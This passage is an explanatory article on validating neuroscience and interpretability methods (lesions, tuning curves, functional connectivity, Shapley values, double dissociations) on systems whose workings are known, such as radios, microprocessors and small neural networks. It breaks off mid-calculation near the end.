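# Testing neuroscience and interpretability methods on fully known systems

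## Why test an analysis method on a system already understood

Neuroscientists study how the activity of nerve cells produces perception, memory and movement. Researchers in interpretability, a branch of machine learning, similarly study how the numbers inside a trained artificial neural network turn an input into an output. Both groups depend on analysis methods such as disabling parts, recording activity while some condition changes, and looking for parts whose activity rises and falls together. These methods nearly always produce a result, but it is much harder to find out whether the result is true, because nobody knows the correct answer for a brain or a large trained network in advance.

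A researcher can test an analysis method on a known system, one whose parts, connections and working principle people already understand, usually because they designed it. The researcher applies the method as if they did not know how the system works, then compares the result with the ground truth, which is the correct answer known independently of the method.

### The missing answer key

Neurologists have long inferred what a brain area does from the abilities patients lose when a stroke damages it. The statistical methods now used for this inference give conflicting results. Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues (2024), in *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches*, point out that researchers cannot determine which method is right from patient records, since nobody knows each area's true contribution in those patients.

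A dispute over lesion network mapping shows how hard it is to check a method when the right answer is unknown. Patients with the same condition, such as epilepsy, often have damage in different places. As The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool* describes it, researchers use a reference map of healthy people's brain connections to work out which networks each damaged spot probably disrupts, then combine the results into one network for the condition. Martijn van den Heuvel's team reanalysed data from several such studies. According to VU Amsterdam, the team found that the method repeatedly samples the same standard map, so that very different inputs, even randomly generated brain changes, lead to the same general networks. The Transmitter's *Overdue debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* reports that Siddiqi, a researcher who has co-authored more than 30 papers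 using the method, tried to break it with strict statistical tests and found its output specific to the condition every time. The dispute is still open. Nobody knows the true network for epilepsy, but random damage is a useful test because it has no condition behind it, so a sound method should find no network specific to one.

Interpretability has the same gap. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks, says the field has no accepted measure of whether an explanation is faithful to the network. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) says methods should identify the same mechanism on every run, since otherwise an apparent finding may be noise. That requirement is sensible but weak, because a flawed method can meet it. If van den Heuvel's team is right, the problem with lesion network mapping is that its results are too consistent.

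Researchers also can't judge an explanation by whether it feels right. Lindsay (2022) writes in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* that people can easily find stories in complicated systems even though such systems are hard to understand, and quotes the philosopher Carl Craver: "the pleasure of understanding is often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding."

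### What a failure or a success is worth

Every method rests on assumptions about the data. If a known system meets all of them and the method still leads a competent user to a false conclusion, then meeting the assumptions does not guarantee a true conclusion on other systems either. The method's results on brains may still be correct, but they need support from other evidence, such as a second experiment that would come out differently if the conclusion were wrong.

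If a method recovers the truth about one system, that is a reason to trust it only on systems that are similar in the ways that matter to the method. Those ways depend on how the method works. Whether parts can stand in for one another matters for a method that disables parts, while a method that looks for parts whose activity rises and falls together can be affected by an outside signal that drives many of them at once.

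Lindsay argues that the known system only has to satisfy the method's assumptions and doesn't have to work like a brain, because a useful method should reveal something about two animals of different species even if they solve the same task differently. It is easy to construct an unfair test by violating those assumptions. For example, some neuroscientists study how random fluctuations in the activity of different cells are correlated across trials. Most artificial networks have no random fluctuations, so if this analysis failed on them, that would not be evidence against it.

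When a method fails on a known system, its defenders can always reply that brains differ from that system in some other way. This reply is often fair, and it adds a previously unstated condition to the method. Researchers can then check whether brains meet that condition.

### Three grades of "known"

Test systems differ in how much of the truth their users hold.

Engineers choose a computer chip's parts and connections for a purpose, and they can explain the chip at every level, from a single transistor to a running program. Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to one such chip, the 6502 microprocessor, in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* When a system's design is known, researchers can check a method's answers to every kind of question about it, including what a good explanation would look like.

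In a simulated circuit, the researcher chooses which model cells connect to which and writes the equations for how each cell responds to its inputs. A computer then calculates the activity. The researcher can check in the program whether cell 12 connects to cell 40, but it may be much harder to tell from the program what the activity as a whole accomplishes, because a few hundred simple cells with feedback can behave in ways their programmer did not foresee.

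A learning algorithm sets the connection strengths in a trained network, so researchers may not know the principle by which the network works. They can still read every unit and change every connection, which no experimenter can do with a living brain. The network is therefore fully observable, but it is a known system only once somebody has worked out the principle. Lindsay nevertheless recommends such networks as test systems, using further experiments on the network in place of a known answer to check a method's results.

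One drawback of testing a method on a system already understood is that the researcher may steer the analysis towards the known answer and then credit the method with finding it.

### Lesions, tuning curves and functional connectivity

Three tools recur in nearly every case, and all three have household equivalents.

A lesion experiment disables part of a system to see what the system can no longer do. In artificial networks this is usually called ablation. Unscrewing a fuse to learn which rooms go dark is a simple example. The results are harder to interpret in a brain, because the rest of the brain reorganises itself after the damage. *Investigating the network consequences of focal brain lesions* compared real damage with simulated removal of the same areas and showed that real damage had effects beyond the loss of the part.

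A tuning curve gives a unit's average activity as a function of some variable. Inman (2006), in *Tuning in to How Neurons Distinguish between Stimuli*, describes cells that fire most when a cat sees vertical stripes and less and less as the stripes rotate. A café could plot its ice cream sales against the outdoor temperature in the same way, and the curve would be accurate, but it would not show that the café's job is to measure temperature. Even when a cell does carry information about a stimulus, its curve can be misread. Two similar stimuli are often easiest to tell apart on the slope of the curve, where a small change in the stimulus makes a large change in firing, although people sometimes assume that the cell stands for the stimulus at the peak. Butts and Goldman (2006), in *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, found that either the peak or the slope can be the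 right place to look, depending on the experiment and on how variable the cell's responses are.

Functional connectivity is statistical dependence between the activities of two parts. For example, the activities of the lamps in two neighbouring houses are strongly dependent because both households turn them on when it gets dark, even though no wire connects them. *Is functional brain connectivity atypical in autism?*, a review of brain-recording studies, distinguishes functional connectivity from structural connectivity (physical links) and effective connectivity (causal influence). It warns that researchers often use "connectivity" alone for any of the three, although measures of them can agree surprisingly little.

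### Three levels of explanation

Grading an answer requires knowing what kind of answer the question calls for. The usual scheme for classifying answers comes from the vision scientist David Marr, who illustrates it with a supermarket cash register.

The top level is what problem the machine solves and why it solves that one. A cash register adds because of what people expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately costs the same as paying for them together, and returning an item cancels its price. These conditions define addition. The middle level is the procedure, which includes a way of writing numbers and steps for combining them, such as adding the last digits first and carrying. The bottom level is the physical parts, which may be cogs or transistors.

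The levels constrain one another only loosely. For example, a child with a pencil may follow the same procedure as the cash register, even though entirely different physical parts carry it out. An earlier version, in Marr and Poggio's *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, had four levels, including one for mechanisms between the procedure and the hardware.

When we test methods, the scheme guards against mistaking a correct description of a system's parts for an understanding of what the system does. Someone could have a complete and correct wiring diagram of the cash register, which is an answer at the bottom level, without realising that the machine adds. Marr urged extreme caution in inferring procedures from recordings of nerve cells, especially before one knows what problem the cells have to solve.

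### A smoke alarm with three parts

Take a smoke alarm with two detectors, *a* and *b*, on the same ceiling, and a power supply, *p*. The bell rings if at least one detector reacts and the power is on:

output = (*a* OR *b*) AND *p*

Each letter is 1 when the part is active and 0 otherwise. When smoke fills the hall, both detectors react. We then disable parts by holding them at 0.

| Disabled | Calculation | Bell |
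|---|---|---|
| nothing | (1 OR 1) AND 1 = 1 | rings |
| *a* | (0 OR 1) AND 1 = 1 | rings |
| *b* | (1 OR 0) AND 1 = 1 | rings |
| *p* | (1 OR 1) AND 0 = 0 | silent |
| *a* and *b* | (0 OR 0) AND 1 = 0 | silent |

An experimenter who disables one part at a time sees only the first four rows, and could wrongly conclude that the detectors, *a* and *b*, do nothing and that the power supply, *p*, computes the output. In fact, each detector compensates for the loss of the other, as the last row shows. The power supply is in the same state whether or not there is smoke, so it cannot be what distinguishes the two cases.

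Every observation in the table is correct. The error is inferring that *a* has no function because the bell still rings without *a*, and measuring the same four rows more carefully would not fix that error.

Recording the parts' activity instead of disabling them gives nearly the opposite result. Suppose wisps of smoke set off each detector half the time, independently of the other, while the power never fails. The bell then rings every time *a* reacts and half the time when *a* does not, so *a* has a correlation of about 0.58 with the bell, as does *b*. The power supply never varies, so it has no correlation with anything. An analysis of functional connectivity would identify the detectors but miss the power supply, the one part the alarm cannot work without.

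Disabling parts in combination partly corrects this error. A standard way to summarise the combinations is the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly among those who produced it. The calculation adds the three parts to an empty box in each of the six possible orders, and each time credits the part whose addition first makes the bell ring in the smoke. The power supply gets the credit in four orders, *a* in one and *b* in one, so the values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The detectors now get some credit, but the power supply still has the highest value, so a reader who takes that to mark the part that does the computing will still wrongly pick the power supply.

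### Backup parts in larger systems

A system with three parts is easy to understand by inspection, but one with 19 is already hard. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) evolved a network of 19 neurons to play the arcade game Space Invaders. It scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for a human. They disabled every neuron and every connection, one at a time. Removing neuron 0 and all 11 of its connections did almost no harm, yet cutting only its connection to itself did more harm than cutting any other single connection in the network.

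Neuron 0 triggers the move "do nothing", and its connection to itself keeps its activity down. If only that connection is cut, input from another neuron raises neuron 0's activity until "do nothing" overrides the other moves, and the player stands still and gets shot. This doesn't happen if the whole neuron is removed or if both connections are cut.

Fakhar and Hilgetag estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders and ranked neuron 0 as the most influential. They conclude that single lesions gave a biased ranking. That conclusion depends partly on how "most influential" is defined, because nobody had an independent measure of it and the Shapley value served as the standard. They also say that the value measures how much a part contributes and does not reveal what it computes. The mechanism they traced in the network's activity is stronger evidence, and it is enough to show that a part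 can matter even when lesioning it does no harm.

Zavaglia and colleagues combined real brain damage from 581 stroke patients, divided over 41 brain areas, with an invented function, so they knew which areas were responsible. In each simulation, they chose one or two areas to produce the function and calculated every patient's score by that rule. In some simulations either of two areas was enough (an OR, like the two detectors), and in others the function needed both (an AND). They then tested whether four inference methods could identify the responsible areas.

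The most familiar method compares, one area at a time, patients who have damage there with patients who do not. When a single area was responsible for the function in an all-or-nothing way, this method always identified it, but it also wrongly identified, on average, about 21 of the 40 areas that had nothing to do with the function. This probably happens because a blocked blood vessel damages neighbouring areas together, so an uninvolved area next to the responsible one also appears responsible. Two methods that consider all areas jointly, one of them based on the Shapley value, made no errors on the same task.

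With two areas and an OR rule, the joint methods classified 93 and 98 per cent of areas correctly, against 47 per cent for the area-by-area comparison. When the score was instead the average health of the two areas, the joint methods' accuracy fell to 64 and 52 per cent, though most of the areas they wrongly implicated received little weight. The high accuracy therefore applies to functions that fail all at once, and a neurologist would first need some reason to think that the function being studied fails that way. The figures are also somewhat inflated, because Zavaglia and colleagues trained the joint methods in two or three ways and kept the most accurate version. Nobody can make that choice with real patients, because the correct answer is unknown.

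## The radio and the computer as thought experiments

Some of the best-known tests of biologists' methods on machines are thought experiments. They use radios and computers because engineers know how these work, so a reader can see where the imagined researchers go wrong.

### The howling radio

An early version comes from Richard Gregory, a British psychologist who studied perception. Gregory (1961) proposed treating the brain as an engineering problem and looking to engineering principles for answers to biologists' questions. His example was a radio that howls when someone removes a part. In *Gadgets and understanding the brain*, an interview he recorded in 2006, Gregory says he first made the argument in his first paper, at an early meeting on artificial intelligence at Britain's National Physical Laboratory.

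An amplifier howls when enough of its output leaks back into its input, as happens when a singer holds a microphone too near a loudspeaker. Suppose a radio's amplifier multiplies its input by 50, and 1 per cent of the output leaks back in step with the original signal. A small disturbance returns at 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 times its original size, halves again on the next trip and dies away. If removing a resistor that limited the amplification raises it to 150, the disturbance returns at 1.5 times its original size and grows with every trip until the radio howls.

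The howl that follows the resistor's removal comes from the amplifier and the leak, which are both still in the radio. The resistor may simply have set the volume, though a neurologist might conclude that it was a howl suppressor. Gregory argued that removing a part leaves a different system, in which every remaining part works under changed conditions. A new symptom after a brain injury therefore shows what the rest of the brain does without the missing part. The same reasoning applies to the Space Invaders player that froze after a single cut.

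Gregory thought brain imaging had the same problem, since a region that "lights up" is also interacting with all the others. But he accepted that functions such as vision have rough locations in the brain.

### Cataloguing a radio

Yuri Lazebnik, a cell biologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, made this kind of argument famous. He studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves, when biologists were publishing about 10,000 papers a year on it. *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (Lazebnik, 2002) describes the paradox that the more facts his colleagues gathered, the less they seemed to understand. After more than 23,000 publications on p53, a protein that suppresses tumours, its function seemed more mysterious than ever.

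He suspected a flaw in how biologists approach problems, and remembered a mathematics teacher who told him to test an approach on a problem with a known solution. He picked a broken transistor radio. It had about a hundred parts, roughly as many as the kinds of molecule in a reasonably complex cell signalling pathway. Both the radio and the pathway convert a signal from one form into another.

His imagined biologists know only that the radio is a box that should play music. They raise money to buy many identical working radios to compare with the broken one. After working out how to open the radios, they sort the parts into families by appearance, such as square metal objects, round coloured objects with two legs, and round objects with three. They also test whether colour matters by recolouring parts. The music still plays, though a trained ear may detect some distortion, and the experiments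 lead to many published papers.

Then they remove parts one at a time, or shoot metal particles at whole radios and look for the broken part in those that malfunction. A lucky researcher finds a wire whose loss stops the music and names it the Serendipitously Recovered Component (Src). The wire turns out to be the only link between the rest of the radio and a long extendable object, which is named the Most Important Component (Mic). Further studies establish that Mic should be metal and that longer is better. A student in another laboratory then shows that some radios play well without Mic but need a graphite object, the Really Important Component (Ric). The two camps argue until somebody discovers a switch that determines whether a radio needs Mic or Ric, and names it the Undoubtedly Most Important Component (U-Mic).

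Lazebnik leaves readers to work out what these parts are. Mic is the telescopic aerial, Ric is presumably the internal rod aerial that such radios use for medium wave, and the switch selects the waveband. Each laboratory's finding was correct for the waveband its radios were set to. The laboratories disagreed because they ranked parts by what happened when they were missing, without asking what each part was for.

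Eventually the biologists have a full catalogue of the parts, the connections, and the effects of removing parts singly and in combination. Lazebnik then asks whether this catalogue helps them repair the radio.

### A fault that leaves no trace

Comparing a broken radio with working ones is sometimes enough to fix it. If a part that is red in the working radios is black in the broken one and smells of burnt paint, replacing it with a new red one will probably make the radio play again. Lazebnik sees the same hope of a cure from replacing one part in the drug industry's search for a single faulty molecule behind each disease.

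But the old radio also has adjustable parts, and several may be out of adjustment even though none is broken. They look the same and have the same connections as in a working radio, so the catalogue doesn't help find the problem.

The physics of a tuned circuit shows why. A coil of inductance *L* and a capacitor of capacitance *C* together pick out signals near the frequency

f = 1 / (2π√(LC))

A 250-microhenry coil and a 101-picofarad capacitor tune a radio to 1,000 kilohertz, in the medium-wave band. If the capacitance is 10 per cent too high, the frequency drops to 1,000/√1.1, or about 953 kilohertz, and the listener hears a different station or just noise. Removing the capacitor from a working radio shows that reception depends on it, but not that its value should be 101 picofarads. If three such parts have the wrong values, correcting one may make no audible difference, so someone who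 adjusts them one at a time can't tell whether they are making progress. Lazebnik compares the biologists' chances of repairing such a radio to those of a monkey typing a Burns poem.

An engineer or a trained repairman could almost certainly fix the radio, and Lazebnik attributes the difference to language. Biologists draw diagrams with a favourite protein in the middle and two-way arrows to everything else. The arrows carry no quantities, so the diagrams predict very little. Circuit diagrams use standard symbols, which let an engineer recognise an amplifier in an unfamiliar device. They also give the value of each part, so the engineer can calculate the expected voltage at any point and look for the fault where the measured voltage differs. Biochemists can find enzymes in a similar way, when measured reaction rates differ from calculated ones. Lazebnik wanted biology students to learn a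 formal, quantitative language for cells that was as easy to start with as BASIC was for programming.

The biologists in Lazebnik's radio story fail partly because he limits their methods. They sort, remove and cut parts, but never put a meter across one or feed a test signal into the aerial. Real laboratories do measure concentrations and rates, so the story is a stronger argument against cataloguing than against experiments in general. Lazebnik concedes that his metaphor may slightly exaggerate how ineffective purely experimental work is.

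### Neuroscientists with a computer

Brown (2014) applied the argument to brains in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*. A group of neuroscientists come across a computer, and each studies it with the method of their own speciality.

One researcher puts electrodes all over the motherboard, as if recording an EEG from a scalp. She finds higher voltages at the disk controller, which manages traffic to and from the hard disk, whenever the computer uses the disk. Others build a camera that records heat, the counterpart of a brain scanner. They first list which parts warm up during which tasks. They then study functional connectivity and call the processor a hub because its activity correlates with that of so many other parts. They also find a network in the idle computer, but don't know that it exists because an idle machine still moves data between memory and disk and checks its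 own temperature. When they compare 25 normal computers with 25 that have a broken disk controller, they find a weaker correlation between processor and controller in the broken ones, which they can use to diagnose other machines.

A neurophysiologist lowers a fine electrode into a part of the processor that does arithmetic and records from a spot that carries a single binary digit. The spot responds to some numbers more than others, so he concludes that the region represents numbers. In a simplified case, the spot carries the binary digit worth 4, which is 1 for the numbers 4 to 7, 0 for 8 to 11, and 1 again for 12 to 15. His tuning curve would accurately show two peaks, but the digit is not a detector for either group of numbers, and nobody could learn from the curve how the circuit adds.

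The neuropsychologist reasonably objects that only damage can show whether a part is necessary. She gathers a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows in various places, tests them extensively and selects the few with a specific display problem. Their damage overlaps at the video card, so she concludes that the display needs the video card. Brown's example favors the method by having it implicate only the correct part. In the simulated strokes of Zavaglia and colleagues, comparing patients one area at a time also implicated many uninvolved areas.

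Most of what these specialists report is true. The display does need the video card, and the disk controller does play a key role in reading the disk. Brown complains that nobody has worked out how the parts produce the behaviour, so nobody could build a computer from the findings. Gregory's neurologist, by contrast, draws a false conclusion about what a part does. A further experiment might correct that conclusion, but more true findings like those of Brown's specialists would not explain how the computer works.

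Brown wants neuroscientists to share a mathematical framework, as engineers share circuit theory, and to learn enough modelling to test proposed mechanisms against data. He says the moral of his story is not that the brain is a computer.

### Repair as a test of understanding

Lazebnik judges his biologists by whether they can repair the radio. This test is demanding in that publishing papers is not enough to pass it, but people can repair things they do not understand. Anyone can replace a burnt part, and Brown's imaging team could diagnose and replace a broken disk controller without knowing how it works. People can also understand things they can't repair, for instance if they lack spare parts. Lazebnik's own radio was still broken when he published, which he attributes partly to a lost circuit diagram.

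An out-of-tune radio is a better test of understanding than a burnt one, because a repairer cannot find the fault by looking for the odd part out. The more kinds of unfamiliar fault a repairer can fix, the harder it is to attribute the success to luck or copying. Brown prefers a stricter standard, taken from the physicist Richard Feynman, that if we cannot recreate something, perhaps we have not understood it.

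In *Can a biologist fix a smartphone?*, the plant biologist Sophien Kamoun (2017) separates repair from understanding more sharply. He compares the genome to software and points out that a programmer can write a new app without deep knowledge of the phone's electronics. Biologists who edit genomes can likewise alter an organism by making educated guesses from comparisons of genes and their functions across related organisms. If so, changing a system successfully is weak evidence of understanding all of it. It is still evidence of understanding part of it, since the programmer has to know how the phone's existing software accepts new instructions.

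### What an imagined failure can prove

Lazebnik and Brown made up the experiments in these stories, including the results. This doesn't matter for showing that an inference is unsafe, which takes only one possible counterexample. The howling radio is a counterexample to the rule that if a symptom appears when a part is removed, the part's job was to prevent that symptom. Readers can check this with the arithmetic above.

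We cannot learn how often the inference fails in cells or brains by thinking about radios. It might mislead researchers in one lesion study out of fifty or in most of them. Jonas and Kording at least obtained real results instead of imagined ones when they took up Lazebnik's question as an experiment on the 6502 chip.

Lazebnik argues that the failure carries over to cells because an approach that works badly on a simple system is unlikely to work better on a complex one. This is plausible if complexity is the only relevant difference between radios and cells. But organisms can also be bred, which allows experiments that are impossible on radios. Gregor Mendel, for example, learned a great deal about heredity by crossing pea plants.

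### Replies from biologists

Kamoun's main objection to Lazebnik is that organisms carry leftovers from their ancestors, whereas engineers design a radio for a purpose. He imagines aliens who measure every signal in a smartphone and model it perfectly, yet cannot tell why its keyboard begins with QWERTY, because the reason lies in the history of the typewriter. One alien notices that some phones in London have AZERTY keyboards, finds that the layout correlates with the owner's language, and later comes across old typewriters in an antique shop. Kamoun argues that good biologists likewise compare populations that vary slightly, rather than studying only one model of radio or phone.

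A circuit diagram leaves out this history, but Lazebnik's repairman only needs to know how the radio works. Similarly, one can know how a phone registers a key press without knowing why the letters are in that order.

Evolution also complicates Lazebnik's remedy. Schultz (2023), in *mSphere of Influence*, finds the comparison between cells and radios useful, but notes that a radio, unlike a cell, comes with an instruction manual. He reads Lazebnik's essay alongside a paper by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell about an evolved radio. Engineers read a circuit diagram quickly by spotting standard units such as amplifiers, but an evolved circuit may not consist of units that any engineer would recognise.

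Others reply that molecular biology has been a success. Brown grants that it led to many, if not all, of the drugs now on the market, and asks only whether biologists are missing greater breakthroughs. Michael (2025), in *Can a plant biologist fix a thermostat?*, describes how plant biologists concentrated on one small species, *Arabidopsis thaliana*, and produced a rush of gene discoveries and a "parts list" of plant genes. Other researchers could test their ideas quickly using plants that each lacked a particular gene. Biologists are now combining such data into computer models of plants. A catalogue of parts can therefore be useful long before anybody understands the whole, a possibility that Lazebnik's story barely allows for.

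Molecular biologists also made progress by testing hypotheses, not just by cataloguing. As *A Behind-the-Scenes Story of Precision Medicine* recounts, from 1953 onward they worked out in outline how DNA replicates and how cells make proteins and regulate their genes. Small teams, or even individuals, framed a hypothesis, designed a decisive experiment and had an answer within months at most. Lazebnik's biologists never propose a theory of how a radio works that an experiment could refute. The early molecular biologists made this progress without anything like a circuit diagram of the cell, which suggests that the radio biologists' lack of hypotheses hurts them at least as much as their lack of a formal language.

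Michael says that Lazebnik's call for a standard language led to ontologies, which are controlled vocabularies that let biologists describe genes from different species in the same terms. This seems to give Lazebnik too much credit, because geneticists had begun the best-known one, the Gene Ontology, before his essay appeared. Ontologies also lack some of what Lazebnik asked for, because they standardise the names of parts and processes but don't give quantities, such as the value to which a repairman should set a radio's capacitor.

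## Double dissociations in damaged neural networks without modules

Gregory's radio shows the danger of removing one part and naming it after whatever goes wrong. Neuropsychologists, who study the mind through the effects of brain damage, have a stronger argument based on two patients, one who can do task A but not task B and another who can do B but not A. They call this pattern a double dissociation, and many of them have taken it to show that the mind has a separate module for each task. In the 1990s several researchers tested this inference on artificial neural networks whose layout they had chosen, so they knew whether the networks had modules.

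### Why one patient is not enough

Medler and colleagues (2005) describe the classic example. Broca's patients, who had damage towards the back of the left frontal lobe, understood speech fairly well but could not speak. Wernicke's patients, who had damage in the upper rear part of the temporal lobe, could speak but understood little.

Either group alone would be weaker evidence. If speaking and understanding depended on the same tissue but speaking were harder, moderate damage would stop speech and spare comprehension. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) describes a similar effect that the psychologist Karl Lashley reported in rats. Rats had serious trouble with a complex maze after losing more than 15 per cent of the cortex, wherever the damage was, but could still run a simple maze after losing as much as 50 per cent. A rat missing 30 per cent would therefore struggle with the complex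 maze but still run the simple one, even if both habits depended on the same cortex.

If speaking is harder than comprehension, difficulty could explain why a patient loses speech and keeps comprehension, but not the reverse. Hans-Lukas Teuber, who introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955, therefore asked for two patients with damage in different places, each unimpaired on the task that the other fails.

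Real patients usually have some trouble with both tasks, and damage to a single shared resource can then look like a double dissociation. Suppose one patient has 80 per cent of the resource left and scores 95 on task A and 80 on task B. Another has 30 per cent left and scores 20 on A and 40 on B. The first patient does better on A than on B, and the second does better on B than on A. But the first patient outscores the second on both tasks, and performance on A may fall faster than performance on B as the resource shrinks. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, calls such a case a resource artefact. To rule it out, each patient must outscore the other on one of the tasks. A single shared resource can't produce that result if having less of it never improves performance.

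Two patients with reading problems meet this stricter criterion. KT could read every regular word and every made-up word, but only 47 per cent of irregular words (those that break the usual spelling rules, such as "pint", which doesn't rhyme with "mint"). WB could read 90 per cent of real words but could not read even the simplest made-up ones. Some psychologists concluded that people read by two routes, one that looks up known words and one that applies spelling rules.

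### A network that reads by way of meaning

The best-known challenge to inferring modules from double dissociations is Plaut (1995), *Double dissociation without modularity*. Plaut damaged a network that converted written words into sounds through their meanings and had no part dedicated to one kind of word.

He wanted to explain why two patients had opposite reading problems. People with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder caused by brain damage, make errors of meaning when they read aloud, such as saying "tree" for "forest". They usually read concrete words much better than abstract ones. One patient, PW, read 67 per cent of concrete words and 13 per cent of abstract words. By 1993 researchers had described more than 30 people with deep dyslexia, but Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep dyslexia*, knew of only one patient, CAV, who read abstract words better. CAV read 55 per cent of abstract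 words and 36 per cent of concrete ones. He could not read "milk" or "tree" but could read "applause" and "evidence".

This is a double dissociation even by the stricter test, because PW did better than CAV on concrete words (67 against 36 per cent) and CAV did better than PW on abstract words (55 against 13 per cent). The traditional conclusion would be that the brain handles concrete and abstract meanings in separate modules.

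Plaut and Shallice had described the network a few years earlier, in *Effects of Word Abstractness in a Connectionist Model of Deep Dyslexia* (1991). They trained it on 40 short words, in pairs of one concrete and one abstract word that differed by one letter, such as "rope" and "role" or "coat" and "cost". They defined each word's meaning by hand as a selection from 98 features, such as "living" or "has duration". Concrete words had 18.2 features on average and abstract words 4.7. This difference was an assumption, but it had some support from an earlier study, which found that the easier a word is to picture, the easier people find it to make statements about what it refers to, with a correlation of 0.88.

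A word passed through the network in several steps:

1. Thirty-two units represented the letters.
2. The letter units sent signals through 10 intermediate units to 98 meaning units, one for each feature. The pattern that arrived there was often only roughly right.
3. The meaning units exchanged signals with 10 "clean-up" units. This feedback loop pulled a rough pattern towards the nearest meaning the network had learned.
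4. A second network with a similar structure turned the finished meaning into speech sounds.

Concrete and abstract words used the same letter units, meaning units and clean-up units. The feedback loop uses the features present to restore missing ones, so it worked better for concrete words, which had 18 features, than for abstract words, which had four or five. Concrete words therefore came to rely more on the clean-up units, and abstract words more on the direct path from the letters.

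Removing connections between the letter units and the intermediate units mainly harmed performance on abstract words, because the clean-up units could still repair many of the concrete ones. Removing connections to the clean-up units mainly harmed performance on concrete words, though Plaut and Shallice saw this reversal only when the damage was severe. A neuropsychologist who tested the two damaged networks without knowing how they worked could easily have concluded, wrongly, that there were separate modules for concrete and abstract words.

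Plaut also compared the effects of lesions of equal size in the same place that differed only in which connections were randomly removed. Damage to either pathway could produce either deficit, so two copies of the network with the same amount of damage at the same site could form a double dissociation. Plaut saw this as a particular problem for studies of single patients, because one patient can't show whether a deficit is typical of damage to that place.

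The network is only partly successful as a model of the patients. It explains why the usual pattern favours concrete words and why the reverse is rare. But CAV is difficult to match, because he made no more errors of meaning than expected by chance, so he may not have been reading entirely through meaning. Hints about a word's category did help him, which suggests that he was reading at least partly through meaning. Even if the network is wrong about CAV, it is a counterexample to the inference because it produces opposite deficits without a module for either kind of word.

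### Small networks and large ones

In *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, Bullinaria and Chater (1993) used a simpler task with a rule and exceptions. Their network had 8 inputs, 16 hidden units (units between input and output) and 8 outputs. It had to copy an eight-digit string of ones and zeros, except that when the first four digits were all the same, it had to flip the last three. For example, 00101101 stayed the same, while 11110010 became 11110101. Of the 256 possible strings, 224 followed the copying rule and 32 were exceptions.

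After training they damaged the network in various ways and counted the errors. The strongest dissociations in one typical network included these:

| Damage | Errors on rule items | Errors on exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| All connections rescaled by the same factor | 0.0% | 96.9% |
| One hidden unit removed | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| A different hidden unit removed | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| One input connection removed | 0.4% | 50.0% |
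| A different input connection removed | 41.5% | 0.0% |

The last two rows form a double dissociation, each from the loss of one connection. Bullinaria and Chater found that a few units and connections had a large influence on the output without performing any identifiable function. Taken literally, the inference from a double dissociation would imply separate mechanisms for the rule and the exceptions, but they found none.

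Dissociations also appeared in networks that had learned nothing. In 10,000 tests of networks with random connection strengths, 293 showed a difference between rule items and exceptions so large that chance should produce it only once in a thousand tests, or about 10 times in all. The statistical test treats every error as an independent event, but one faulty connection can cause errors on many strings at once, which probably explains much of the excess. On another task, in which a different kind of rule defined the exceptions, dissociations were rarer than chance predicted. The number of apparent dissociations therefore depended heavily on the task, even in untrained networks.

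In a longer 1995 paper, which Bullinaria later reviewed, he and Chater found that double dissociations disappeared as they enlarged the networks, leaving only one-way dissociations. The networks always lost the exceptions first, whether the damage removed units, removed connections, weakened all connections together or added random noise to them.

Network size matters because an output unit with few inputs can depend heavily on one of them. Suppose a unit should be on, and it is on whenever its inputs add up to more than zero. If it has four inputs of +10, −7, +3 and −2, the total is 4. Removing the first input changes the total to −6, and the unit gives the wrong answer. If it instead has a hundred inputs of 0.04 each, the total is also 4, but removing any one of them only lowers it to 3.96. Bullinaria therefore recommends checking the ratio of each input to the total, which should be far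 below 1. In the four-input example, the largest ratio is 10/4 = 2.5. In his simulations, networks with 30 hidden units had many ratios above 1, and networks with 100 had very few. He estimates that avoiding the problem can take tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task needs.

The order in which a large network loses its abilities depends on how it learned them. Training adjusts the connections a little for each example, and examples that follow the same rule shift them in the same direction. When Bullinaria gave a partly trained reading network extra practice on "dint", its error on "tint" fell. Practice on "pint" raised the error on "tint", and practice on "comb" hardly affected it. Training on one regular word therefore improves performance on similar ones, which leaves regular words with a wide safety margin. Irregular words end up with a narrower margin because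 training on similar-looking regular words counteracts what the network learns about them, so damage causes errors on irregular words first.

This result partly supports the traditional inference. If a large network without modules can lose its exceptions but never its rules alone, a patient who loses only the rules is evidence against that kind of network. The support is limited to the networks and tasks that Bullinaria and Chater tried, and Bullinaria notes that failing to find a counterexample is always less conclusive than finding one.

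### Two tails of one distribution

In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (1998) took a statistical approach. They trained a network with 200 hidden units to form English plurals and past tenses, such as "houses" from "house" and "mice" from "mouse". Its vocabulary held 2,280 nouns, 26 of them irregular, and 946 verbs, 122 of them irregular. They then damaged one trained network 1,065 times, each time removing a random 3 per cent of the connections from the intact version.

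All the lesions were equally severe, but their effects varied widely. For each type of word, the scores after damage formed a lopsided bell curve, with most lesions causing moderate harm and some causing very little or a great deal. Occasionally a lesion improved the score on one type of word. Lesions that caused more harm on one type of word tended to cause more on the others, but the correlation was loose. Some lesions barely affected performance on irregular nouns but badly damaged it on regular verbs, and others did the reverse. A lesion of the first kind and one of the second make up a double dissociation within a single network.

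Juola and Plunkett argue that something similar may happen in clinics. Most people with head injuries don't have an interesting pattern of symptoms, so nobody writes a paper about them. The patients described in journals come from the edges of the distribution.

A small calculation shows how easily this could produce a double dissociation. Suppose that a certain severity of brain damage leaves people with an average score of 60 on each of two tasks, with a standard deviation of 10, and that the scores follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5. There are no modules. The difference between a person's two scores then averages zero, and its standard deviation is

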